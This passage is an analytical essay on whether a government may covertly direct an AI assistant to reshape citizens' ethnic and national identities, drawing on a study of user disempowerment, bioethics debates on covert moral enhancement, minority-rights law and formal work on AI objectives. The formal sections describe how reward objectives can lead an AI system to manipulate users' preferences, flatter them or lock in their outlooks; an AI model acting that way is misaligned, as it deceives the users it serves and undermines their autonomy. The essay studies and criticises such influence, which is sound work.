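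To address both problems, the company could publish the instructions it gives the assistant, along with sample answers for users from each group, and tell users during the conversation when the instructions apply. The assistant would then be more like a newspaper with a known political line. The company could use this comparison to defend the disclosed versions of the plan, but not the undisclosed one.

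### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

Evidence of what happens when people rely on an assistant helps in assessing arguments about autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Language models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy, and the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

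The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment," in which a person forms false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't true to her own values, or acts in ways that don't fit them. They distinguished conversations that could lead to disempowerment from those with visible signs that it had happened.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. If every adult in the invented country had one conversation a day, 0.076% would be 7,600 conversations a day.

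Visible harm was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no cases in which an assistant had distorted someone's value judgments.

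That zero isn't very reassuring, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately. They could detect a distorted value only if the user recognized it and said so in that conversation, so they would have missed people who hadn't noticed their values shift. They acknowledge this and treat their figures as a likely lower bound.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and under 1% of those about software. Questions about the attack on the market would mostly fall under society and culture.

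The test for distorted value judgments has four levels, which an assessor could apply to the invented assistant:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion, and it may influence her subtly, but she keeps the authority to decide |
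| Moderate | The user regularly relies on it for value judgments, and it becomes the arbiter of right and wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over her moral judgment |

An assistant at the lowest level might answer a question about the attack by explaining what is known, describing how people in both communities see it and asking what matters most to the user. An assistant instructed to favor the nation would lean toward one answer, so it would often score at least "mild". But it might never score higher, because the higher levels depend on users who keep asking it for moral verdicts, which someone who only wants a wedding speech doesn't do.

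This gap is serious because millions of conversations could each be rated "mild" while all leaning in the same direction. To detect that, an assessor would have to compare answers across many users and check whether the assistant had told them about its instructions. The assessor would also need to check the texts that people write with the assistant's help. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions expressed in the finished texts. A guest could therefore give a speech about national unity that he would not have written himself.

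User ratings won't fill the gap. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had visibly taken on false beliefs. They rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. So people seem to object to being led astray mainly when they notice it.

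Among other remedies, Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. In the opt-in version, the assistant could ask each person to write down why she is signing up and what she doesn't want to change. Every few months, it could show her that note and ask whether she wants to continue. This wouldn't fully solve the problem of tainted endorsement, since she would be reading the note with whatever values she had by then. But she could at least see that something had changed, and switch the assistant back if she didn't like it.

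## Deciding who may authorize it, and whether averting war can replace consent

People can refuse an opt-in version, and those most likely to join an attack probably will. A minister who fears that the attack on the market will lead to war could therefore argue that asking for consent is too risky. The people who would die in a war haven't consented to dying either, and a slight change in how citizens see each other may seem minor compared with saving their lives.

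Since 2008, philosophers have debated a similar idea called moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to make people behave better. They have examined in detail when preventing a disaster could justify changing people without their consent, although the debate isn't about chatbots.

### The argument from catastrophe

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who started the debate, argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that human moral feelings developed in small groups with simple tools, when nobody could harm people far away. A few states can now destroy life on Earth, and biological weapons may soon give many more people that power. Among billions of people, some are bound to want to use it. Moral education probably can't remove this danger, so they want research into biological methods of moral enhancement as well. They had already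 concluded in 2008 that a safe and effective method, if one ever exists, should be compulsory.

Persson and Savulescu's argument also relies on the claim that harming is much easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The bioethicist John Harris calls this claim absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he points to a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues are rare, because many lives must already be in danger and the rescuer must be in a position to help. They seem to be right about the invented country, where a few men with petrol could start a war that a thousand friendly neighbors couldn't stop.

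Persson and Savulescu most fear Ultimate Harm, their term for an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A civil war would be far smaller, but they also discuss ethnic hatred. Harris thinks that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which reasoning and education can correct, and he credits education, public disapproval and the law with greatly reducing racism over the past century. Persson and Savulescu agree that these measures help. But they suspect that tolerance often hides a hostility that breaks out when, for example, resources run short, and they cite the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. A person can know that racism is wrong and still not be motivated enough to resist it.

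This is a serious objection to trying accurate information first. A user from the majority might accept that only 8% of the minority approves of the attack and still follow his friends when they set out for revenge. But talk of a shared nation might not hold him back either. In the American megastudy, correcting exaggerated beliefs reduced support for violence more than appealing to national identity did.

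### A machine that stops only grave wrongs

The best-known thought experiment in this debate is the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* as a computer that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It doesn't stop anyone from shoplifting or cheating on their taxes, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it. Persson and Savulescu use the machine to ask whether the horror most people feel at the idea is justified, and they don't expect anyone to build it.

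The machine would make it impossible to commit these crimes, which the law already forbids. In a 2012 paper quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson argue that if this is a loss, the benefit of having no victims outweighs it.

Harris thinks the loss would be much greater. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who can't do wrong aren't choosing to do right, so there is no virtue in what they do.

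Persson and Savulescu answer with a case based on one by Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a device in your brain would force you to choose rightly if you were about to choose wrongly, but you choose rightly for your own reasons, so it never activates. You seem to deserve no less credit than someone without the device.

Another weakness of the argument about virtue is that the victim suffers so that the murderer can have the chance to be virtuous. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* also criticizes Harris for often being inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters.

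Harris (2016) offers a better, later argument in *Moral Blindness*. Imagine that someone has secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but it would be odd to say that you had lost nothing. Robert Sparrow's *Better living through chemistry* gives a more general reason, using Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. Under the God Machine, even people who would never consider murder would be at the mercy of whoever controlled it.

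Harris's argument about virtue hardly applies to the assistant, because users would still be able to do wrong. Tom Douglas similarly argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that some biological methods can weaken a person's biases or temptations without taking away the freedom to be immoral. Sparrow's argument, however, applies in full. The undisclosed version would give the government a hidden way to influence what 10 million people read about each other, and the next government could use it to set them against each other.

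Harris also asks who would oversee the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. But some acts, such as killing innocent people, would stay forbidden forever, and others would stay permitted forever. The machine would stop the assembly from changing this. So even the machine's inventors think some things shouldn't depend on a vote. A critic of the government's request could argue that a citizen's attachment to her own people should be permanently permitted.

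The assistant also lacks the machine's most attractive feature, which is that it prevents terrible acts but otherwise leaves people's values alone. The assistant would try to change everyone's values and might not prevent any terrible acts. The closest everyday equivalent of the machine is an assistant that refuses to help plan an attack. A company can announce that policy openly, and the woman who has built her life around the minority's festivals would not have to change anything.

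### The argument for secrecy

Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, the state should not tell people about it. The case for making it compulsory has three premises:

- The cost of failing to prevent the disaster is indefinitely high.
- There is no way to prevent it without moral bioenhancement.
- The method is safe and effective.

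Crutchfield adds that such a program is a public health measure, like vaccination, so officials should judge it by its effects on the whole population. By that standard, secrecy has several advantages. Nobody can refuse, so the program reaches more people and the disaster becomes less likely. The state doesn't have to fine or jail anyone for refusing, and the rich can't avoid the program by paying a fine. People don't suffer from knowing that the state has overridden their wishes, and they find it easier to accept their new values as their own. Crutchfield admits that an open program is more transparent, and perhaps better for trust and solidarity, but considers these benefits less important.

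Readers who find this conclusion appalling can use the same argument against compulsory enhancement. If compulsory enhancement would have to be secret, and secret enhancement is unacceptable, then enhancement shouldn't be compulsory. Crutchfield accepts that the argument can be used this way.

The philosopher Alexander Zambrano objected that a state may restrict liberty to prevent harm to public health only if the harm is specific, its mechanism is known and the threat is immediate. Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, replied that this standard would rule out tobacco taxes and quarantines for newly discovered diseases. The government in the invented case could accept Zambrano's conditions, because revenge attacks are a specific danger, people understand how they start, and one could happen tonight.

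Crutchfield's claim that secrecy protects liberty is much less convincing. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that people who don't know about a restriction merely think they are freer than they are. People also can't dissent from a program they don't know exists.

The claim about people accepting their new values has a similar problem. Crutchfield argues that all our mental states have outside causes, so a value can be authentic even if someone else secretly gave it to us. Zambrano asks about an evil genius who secretly makes people morally worse. Crutchfield accepts that their new values would be authentic too, which seems a good reason to reject this idea of authenticity.

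Crutchfield's own conditions for public health measures also include public justification, which no official can give for a program while hiding that it exists.

### Where the case for acting without consent breaks down

Even someone who accepts Crutchfield's reasoning would have trouble applying it to the assistant. That reasoning depends on the method working, but the evidence on shared identity leaves open whether the program would reduce violence at all. Crutchfield would still prefer secrecy if a necessary program had a 10% chance of working, though not if it had a 1% chance. But the assistant might also make violence more likely.

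Suppose a war would kill 50,000 people. A secret program has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of war by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points, which saves 100 lives. But a journalist has a 30% chance of exposing the program, which would raise the risk by two points. That adds 0.6 points on average, or 300 deaths, so the program would cause a net average of 200 deaths.

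These numbers are invented, but they show why the horror of war can't settle whether the program is justified. If the war would kill 500,000 people instead, the program would lead to 2,000 more deaths. Higher stakes increase a program's benefit or harm, but they don't determine whether it is beneficial or harmful.

Austin-Eames uses vaccination to make a related point. About 3% of people in Britain refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021. If doctors had secretly given it to them as a flu vaccine, they would have gained 3% in coverage but risked public trust in all vaccines. Crutchfield never estimates how much secrecy adds, which is the figure that matters.

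Most people whom the assistant influences would never have attacked anyone. If 500 people are prepared to attack a market, the program influences 20,000 adults for each potential attacker. The God Machine, by contrast, would interfere only with people about to commit a crime.

Crutchfield answers a similar objection by noting that many children who get vaccines would never have caught the disease, but vaccinating them still makes sense because it stops them from infecting others. Peaceful citizens could similarly contribute to violence, since attackers may rely on neighbors who hide them, repeat rumors or vote for politicians who excuse them. This is the best reason for influencing people who aren't violent. But it depends on a shared identity making people less willing to do these things, and none of the experiments measured that.

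The claim that nothing else would work is the weakest. The government hasn't shown that milder methods, such as accurate information and police at the market, would fail. Persson and Savulescu themselves say it would be fine if education and other ways of improving people's thinking were enough.

The minister also has a timing problem, because any change in identity from everyday use would probably take months. That is too slow to prevent a war that is a week away, and if the war is a year away, there is plenty of time to ask people for their consent.

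Consent doesn't always have to come first. If a false message could turn back a mob that was about to attack, most people would want someone to send it. But that message would deceive only the attackers, and only once, when nothing else could stop them.

### Who could claim the authority

Even if a trial showed that the program would prevent killings that nothing else could, someone would still need the authority to run it. The company can decide how its product works, but people who ask the product for help with a wedding speech haven't given the company any say over which people they see as part of their group. The government has a better claim, since keeping the peace is its job.

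Appiah's idea of soul-making gives some support to the government's case. If a state may help shape citizens' identities to give them a better chance of living well, reshaping those identities to prevent a war seems to qualify, because war makes it hard to live well. But the benefit has to reach the person whose identity changes. The woman who gives up her festivals would be safer but would lose much of what she wanted to live for, while a majority citizen would be just as safe and might give up nothing.

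Defenders of civic nation-building go further and want citizenship and shared institutions, rather than ancestry, to hold a country together. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that free institutions are nearly impossible in a country of different nationalities. In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller argues more moderately that people who share a nationality trust each other more and are more willing to make sacrifices for each other, so the state may promote one, for example in schools. But he thinks citizens should work out what the nation stands for in open debate, and that minorities should be able to change the answer. By that standard, the government could ask the assistant to help people debate the country's founding, but couldn't secretly have it favor one account.

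Will Kymlicka is more suspicious of nation-building. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that people need a culture of their own to make sense of the choices open to them, and that a state can't treat all cultures neutrally. It has to run its schools and courts in some language, usually the majority's. He sees minority rights as a way to make up for the advantage this gives the majority. In a country with several national groups, he thinks people will be loyal to the state only if they believe their own identity can flourish in it. This is an argument for a dual identity.

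In general, Kymlicka also supports protecting a minority from the majority but opposes letting the minority restrict its own members. On his view, the minority's clergy could object to the company changing everyone's assistant, but they couldn't stop a member of their community from opting in.

Amartya Sen worries about groups that treat membership as a person's whole identity. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), he recalls that during the Hindu-Muslim riots of his childhood in 1940s Dhaka, a Muslim laborer named Kader Mia came through the gate of the Sen family's home, bleeding from stab wounds. Mia had risked looking for work in a mostly Hindu area because his family had nothing to eat. He died. His killers saw only a Muslim, though he was also a poor man trying to feed his children, like many of the Hindus who died in the same riots.

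Sen thinks that people commit such violence partly because someone has persuaded them that only one of their identities matters. He wants people to recognize that they belong to many groups, and to decide through their own reasoning how much each one matters. He would probably welcome an assistant that mentions people's trades, neighborhoods and football clubs when they ask about the attack. But if the government decides that the nation should come first, it is making the choice that Sen leaves to each person, even if its motives are much better than those of the people who started the riots.

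So all five writers leave some room for a shared identity, but none offers much support for creating one in secret.

### Why a majority vote doesn't settle it

The government might hold a referendum. Suppose 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority vote for the program. That is 5.6 million plus 0.6 million votes, or 62% of the country, so the program passes even though four in five minority citizens oppose it.

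Losing a vote, on taxes for example, is usually acceptable because the losers can change people's minds and win next time. But a minority of 30% will lose every vote that follows group lines, however well it argues. The majority would also give up little, because the national identity probably already resembles its own.

The program could also influence later votes on whether to keep it. If the undisclosed assistant strengthens people's national identity for a year before the referendum, a yes vote may show only that the assistant worked.

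One remedy is to require a majority in each group. The Northern Ireland Assembly has a similar rule for certain decisions, which need substantial support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. In the hypothetical referendum, the program would fail because only 20% of the minority voted for it.

This would be much fairer, but even a yes vote from both groups has limits. If 60% of the minority accepted the program, 1.2 million of its members would still not have agreed to it. A vote can authorize a tax that some people hate, since living together requires common rules about money. It is much harder to see why it requires common feelings about who "we" are. The 1998 agreement that ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland instead recognized people's right to identify as Irish, British or both.

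### Whether the policy could survive being made public

Another test of the government's authority is whether it could announce the policy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it can't be made public. A ruler who has to hide his plan because everyone would oppose it is treating them unjustly.

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed. He thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Crutchfield's argument for secrecy is similar. But a government may be wrong about when secrecy does good, and secrecy hides the evidence of its mistakes.

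The undisclosed version clearly fails Kant's test if the government keeps it secret because it expects the minority to refuse. The opt-out and opt-in versions can pass if the government announces its real purpose, and not just that it has improved the assistant.

The government can be public about a policy without revealing each use of it. Police forces admit that they use undercover officers without naming them, so citizens can debate the practice. The government could likewise ask parliament for a law that lets officials adjust AI assistants for the sake of unity without announcing each change. Citizens could debate that law, but every user would have reason to doubt whatever the assistant told them about the other group, including a true report that could stop a revenge attack.

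A policy can also pass the test and still be unjust if it depends on force rather than concealment. Kant saw that a ruler with enough power has no need to hide his intentions. China, for example, published its ethnic unity law, including its requirement that parents teach their children to love the Communist Party.

### What the law says

The most relevant treaty is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities and Explanatory Report* (1995). Article 5(2) forbids states from pursuing policies "aimed at assimilation of persons belonging to national minorities against their will". It also requires them to protect people from anyone else who attempts such assimilation, so a government couldn't avoid the rule by having a company do it.

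According to the treaty's explanatory report, Article 5 doesn't prohibit voluntary assimilation or a general integration policy, and Article 6 requires states to encourage tolerance and dialogue between groups. Encouraging a dual identity looks more like integration, while encouraging a one-group identity looks more like assimilation. If officials have the assistant encourage minority users to think of themselves only as nationals, without telling those users, their assimilation is hard to call voluntary.

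Article 3 gives members of a minority the right to choose whether the state treats them as such, and forbids any disadvantage resulting from that choice. An assistant that worked less well for people who opted out would arguably conflict with this. Article 9 lets them receive information in their own language without interference from public authorities, so a secret request to change the assistant's answers in that language would be especially hard to defend. Article 15 requires states to create the conditions for minorities to participate effectively in public affairs that concern them. The explanatory report suggests consulting their representative institutions and involving minorities in studies of the likely effects on them.

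The treaty binds only states that have joined it, and France, for example, has not. Its provisions are also not directly applicable, so users generally couldn't rely on the treaty alone in court.

If the minority is an Indigenous people, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) is stricter. Article 8 gives Indigenous peoples and individuals the right not to be forcibly assimilated, and states should also prevent forced integration. Under Article 19, states should consult Indigenous peoples through their own representatives to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, but it addresses the problem with the referendum because the consent has to come from the people affected.

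Freedom of thought protects everyone, including the majority. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees it, and Article 4 doesn't let states suspend it even in a public emergency. This matters for the minister's argument because a threat of war can justify a curfew but can't suspend this right. What counts as a violation is less clear. Courts have rarely had to decide when influence on a person's thoughts goes too far, and a ban on all attempts to change minds would include election campaigns. Hidden influence on people who expect neutral help is closer to a violation than a feature that is announced and can be turned off.

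The European Union's AI Act would ban the undisclosed version only in some cases. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And this must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

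A small shift in how millions of people see each other would not easily meet these conditions. A regulator could more easily act on a particular decision, such as a minority tenant dropping a valid complaint against her landlord because the assistant had been nudging her toward harmony. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but an assistant that people also use for everyday tasks wouldn't qualify.

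The table gives the likely result for each version, assuming that the rule applies in the country.

| Rule | Undisclosed | Disclosed with opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Probably a breach if it promotes a one-group identity | Doubtful, since not changing a setting is weak evidence of willingness | Allowed if the choice is free |
| UN Declaration | Conflicts with the duty to seek consent first | Needs the people's consent before it starts | Individuals can choose, but the state should still seek the people's consent |
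| Freedom of thought | At serious risk | Probably allowed if the notice is clear and refusing is easy | Allowed |
| EU AI Act | Possibly banned, but significant harm is hard to prove | Probably allowed unless the answers deceive | Probably allowed unless the answers deceive |

The law is therefore least certain about the opt-out version. The company could remove much of the doubt by asking each user to choose "on" or "off", with neither preselected, which would in effect turn it into the opt-in version.

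The opt-in version needs much less authorization from others, because each user agrees to be influenced. But a user from the majority will mostly hear about the minority, whose members haven't agreed to how the assistant describes them. If it says they are "really just like us", the user may feel warmer toward them but know less about them than before. The company should therefore let representatives of both groups review and criticize sample answers before anyone can opt in.

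## Choosing the objective the AI system is given

Even after users have opted in and representatives of both groups have reviewed the sample answers, the company has to decide what its assistant should aim for. The usual aim is to satisfy people's preferences. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two replies they prefer, then rewarding the model for producing more replies like the preferred one. But this aim is unclear when the system can change what people prefer.

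*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests. Now suppose it learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging good habits, so it talks Alice out of her concern. She is then content to eat badly, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

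Similarly, the woman who has built her life around the minority's language and festivals today wants an assistant that helps her keep them going. After a year of hearing about the nation, she might prefer one that talks about the nation. An assistant whose objective is to satisfy her preferences could satisfy the ones she has now or give her new ones that are easier to satisfy.

### A decision problem in which people change

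Engineers often describe a system's choices with a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made one step at a time. At each step, the world is in some state and the system takes an action, which helps determine the next state. A fixed reward function scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

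- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of outlooks a person could have. An outlook, θ, covers anything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each possible next state and next outlook, given the present state, the present outlook and the system's action.
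- R is a family of reward functions, one for each outlook. R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the score that step t gets from outlook θ.

The system's actions can change the person as well as the world, and the same action can score well from one outlook and badly from another. Sometimes one policy is best from every outlook the person could come to hold, and then there is no difficulty. When no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". Someone then has to make a moral choice about which outlooks count before any policy can be called best.

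They define a system as influencing a person if her outlook develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing at every step. For an assistant, doing nothing is hard to define, because it has to call the people in the market something. The obvious substitute baseline is the assistant as it was before the government's request, though that version wasn't neutral either.

### One citizen with two outlooks

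Suppose a citizen of the invented country has either a subgroup-first outlook, in which his ethnic group matters most to him, or a nation-first outlook, in which the nation does. Each month, the assistant either reframes events in terms of the shared nation or leaves the subject alone. Reframing gives him a nation-first outlook the next month. If the assistant stops, he returns to a subgroup-first outlook a month later, much as the effects of persuasion faded in experiments.

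Leaving him alone scores 0 under either outlook. Each month of reframing scores −10 under the subgroup-first outlook and +6 under the nation-first one. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then wants to see more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The table applies each one to the citizen over h months, where h is at least three. R(t; θ) is the score of month t from outlook θ. His outlook is θ₀ at the start, θₜ in month t and θₕ at the end.

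| Objective | What the system maximizes | If he starts subgroup-first | If he starts nation-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(t; θₜ) | Always reframe | Always reframe |
| Final reward | Sum of R(t; θₕ) | Always reframe | Always reframe |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(t; θ₀) | Never reframe | Always reframe |
| Natural shifts reward | Sum of R(t; θ), where θ is the outlook he would have had in month t without the system | Never reframe | Reframe once, then stop |
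| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave his outlook as it would have been without the system | Never reframe | Never reframe |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current month only | Never reframe | Always reframe |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R(t; θ*), where θ* is the outlook the designer considers correct | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total; the system picks among policies that no outlook rates below inaction | Never reframe | Never reframe |

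So the company could get almost any behavior it wanted from the assistant and still say it was serving the citizen's preferences.

### What is wrong with each objective

Real-time reward scores each month by the outlook the citizen has that month. The first month of reframing earns −10, but he is nation-first from then on and every later month earns +6. The total is −4 after two months and +2 after three, so a system that plans at least three months ahead will reframe constantly. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

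They also prove a general result for cases with two outlooks and a permanent shift from one to the other. If the average score after the shift is higher than the best average available without it, real-time reward favors causing the shift once the system plans far enough ahead. An initial objection, however strong, only increases how far ahead the system must plan before this happens.

Real-time reward also adds up scores from different outlooks as if they used the same units. If a point from the nation-first outlook were worth half a point from the subgroup-first one, reframing would take five months instead of three to produce a net gain. There is no agreed way to convert between the two scores.

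Final reward evaluates everything by the outlook the citizen ends up with, on the idea that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But here a single month of reframing is enough to count as a success, because by the end the citizen is nation-first and scores it at +6, and his original objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues see standard training on human comparisons as similar, since people judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery in it may already have worked. The government would also be using final reward if it judged its program by asking citizens a year later whether they were glad of it.

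Initial reward avoids this by using only the outlook the citizen starts with. The system never reframes if he starts subgroup-first, but if he starts nation-first it reframes forever, and would push him back if he became subgroup-first. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking people again periodically may not help, because someone the system has kept in one outlook may repeat that he wants to stay there.

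Initial reward can also push people away from the outlook it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition gets him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

The natural shifts reward uses the outlooks a person would have had without the system, which leaves room for people to change their minds. But it excludes any improvement that people wouldn't have reached on their own. After an attack on a market, a citizen may naturally grow more hateful each month, and the assistant would then serve those increasingly hateful outlooks.

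Constrained real-time reward rules out any policy that influences people, and the system picks the best of those left. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. An assistant under this rule couldn't give the citizen a good argument, because it might convince him.

Myopic reward leaves future rewards out of the system's objective, so the system has no incentive to accept a loss now in order to change someone for a later gain. Our citizen would be safe from it if he started subgroup-first, because only the −10 would count. But a system can influence people without planning to. Clickbait, for example, gains attention now but reduces trust later, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead takes only the attention into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Longer horizons bring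 back slow forms of influence, however, so no horizon is safe in general.

With a privileged reward, whoever sets the objective picks one outlook as correct and judges everything by it. This works if they pick the right one, but people disagree about which outlook is correct. The government in the invented case would pick the nation-first outlook, and the assistant would reframe every month for everyone.

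ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, starts from what they call unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if it does at least as well as inaction from every outlook the person could reach. Writing EU(π; θ) for the expected total score of policy π from outlook θ, the condition is:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ in Θ.

The system picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better from some outlook and at least as good from the rest. This objective has the advantage of only comparing scores from the same outlook, so it needs no exchange rate between outlooks.

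Any reframing fails the test because of the −10. The drawback is that inaction always passes and is often the only policy that does. Under ParetoUD, the assistant couldn't even help a nation-first citizen who wanted to stay that way.

The same numbers could describe a heavy drinker who hates his first month of treatment and is grateful for every month after it. Most people would want an assistant to help him. The numbers in the example therefore can't support a warning against reframing, because whether a change is legitimate depends on facts that the scores leave out. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence looks welcome, without changing the mathematics.

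### When peace is worth the change

So far the citizen's scores have left out peace, which is the purpose of the proposal. Suppose each month of reframing also makes the country calmer, and this is worth 10 points from his subgroup-first outlook. Reframing now scores 0 from that outlook, which is no worse than inaction, and it still scores well from the nation-first one. It therefore passes the test of unambiguous desirability, so ParetoUD selects it. If peace is worth 12 points, reframing scores +2 a month from the subgroup-first outlook he starts with, and is the better choice even under the initial reward objective.

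Such a person doesn't want to care less about his own people, but he would accept it because he doesn't want anyone else's brother killed in a market. His agreement is worth more than the gladness of someone the assistant has already changed, because it comes from the values he has now. The company can also find out whether he agrees by asking him.

But the threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because reframing may not bring peace. If it has only a 50% chance of bringing a peace worth 12, its expected value is 6, and the citizen should refuse. No experiment has shown that talk of a shared nation reduces violence, so even someone who values peace highly could reasonably refuse.

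A program can also appear to pass on average when some people would refuse it. Suppose peace is worth 13 points a month to 2.4 million minority adults and 2 points to the other 600,000. The average is 10.8, so the program appears to pass, but each of the 600,000 has a net loss of 8 points a month. Carroll and colleagues designed their test for one person's outlooks, so it protects people only if the company applies it to each of them separately.

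People can also enjoy peace without contributing to it. Suppose peace arrives only if about a million people take part. One citizen's participation makes almost no difference, so from his subgroup-first outlook he does best if a million others change and he doesn't, which gives him 12 points instead of 2. If everyone reasons this way, nobody takes part and everyone gets 0, though they would all have preferred 2.

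This gives the government a real argument that individual choice could produce too little change. But the government could deal with the problem without overriding anyone. The company could offer a conditional sign-up, in which a user's setting switches on only when a million others have agreed, half of them from the other group. A citizen from the majority who would refuse to go first might well accept this.

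The model can't directly represent a person's objection to being changed. Its scores apply to actions and events, so a citizen who would happily listen to talk about the nation, but objects to an assistant altering what he cares about, can't register that objection separately. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people score the move from one outlook to another. For a proposal to reshape group identities, that score may matter more than any of the others.

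### Limits on influence instead of a single target

Kanwal and Tran (2026) think ParetoUD is so cautious that it would usually recommend doing nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, they argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change that person.

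They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Their limits are these:

- Inner coherence: the system must not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
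- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity is the most useful of these for the invented country. It would weigh against an account of the founding that left out a massacre, since the omission would give readers a false picture of their history. It would also support correcting a majority user who overestimates how many minority citizens approve of the attack.

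Reflective endorsement is much weaker because Kanwal and Tran judge the whole period from the person's outlook at the end, which is also the flaw in final reward. A citizen who has become nation-first would approve of what made him so. Kanwal and Tran chose a single end point for simplicity and mention that a designer could require approval over a longer window, but this helps only a little if the assistant is active throughout that window.

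Bounded influence sets two limits on the distance between a person's preferences and the baseline. The distance at every step must stay under a cap, and the sum of the distances over the whole period must stay within a budget. Suppose the company measures once a week and sets the cap at 0.1 standard deviations and the budget at 1. A dedicated conversation that shifts someone by 0.25 breaks the cap immediately. Everyday use that causes a lasting shift of 0.05 stays under the cap but exceeds the budget in week 21, because the shift is counted again each week. This seems right for group identity, where a slight, permanent lean is more of a worry than a sudden conversion.

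The company would have to do the calculation separately for different kinds of users, because strong identifiers moving away from the nation could cancel out others moving toward it.

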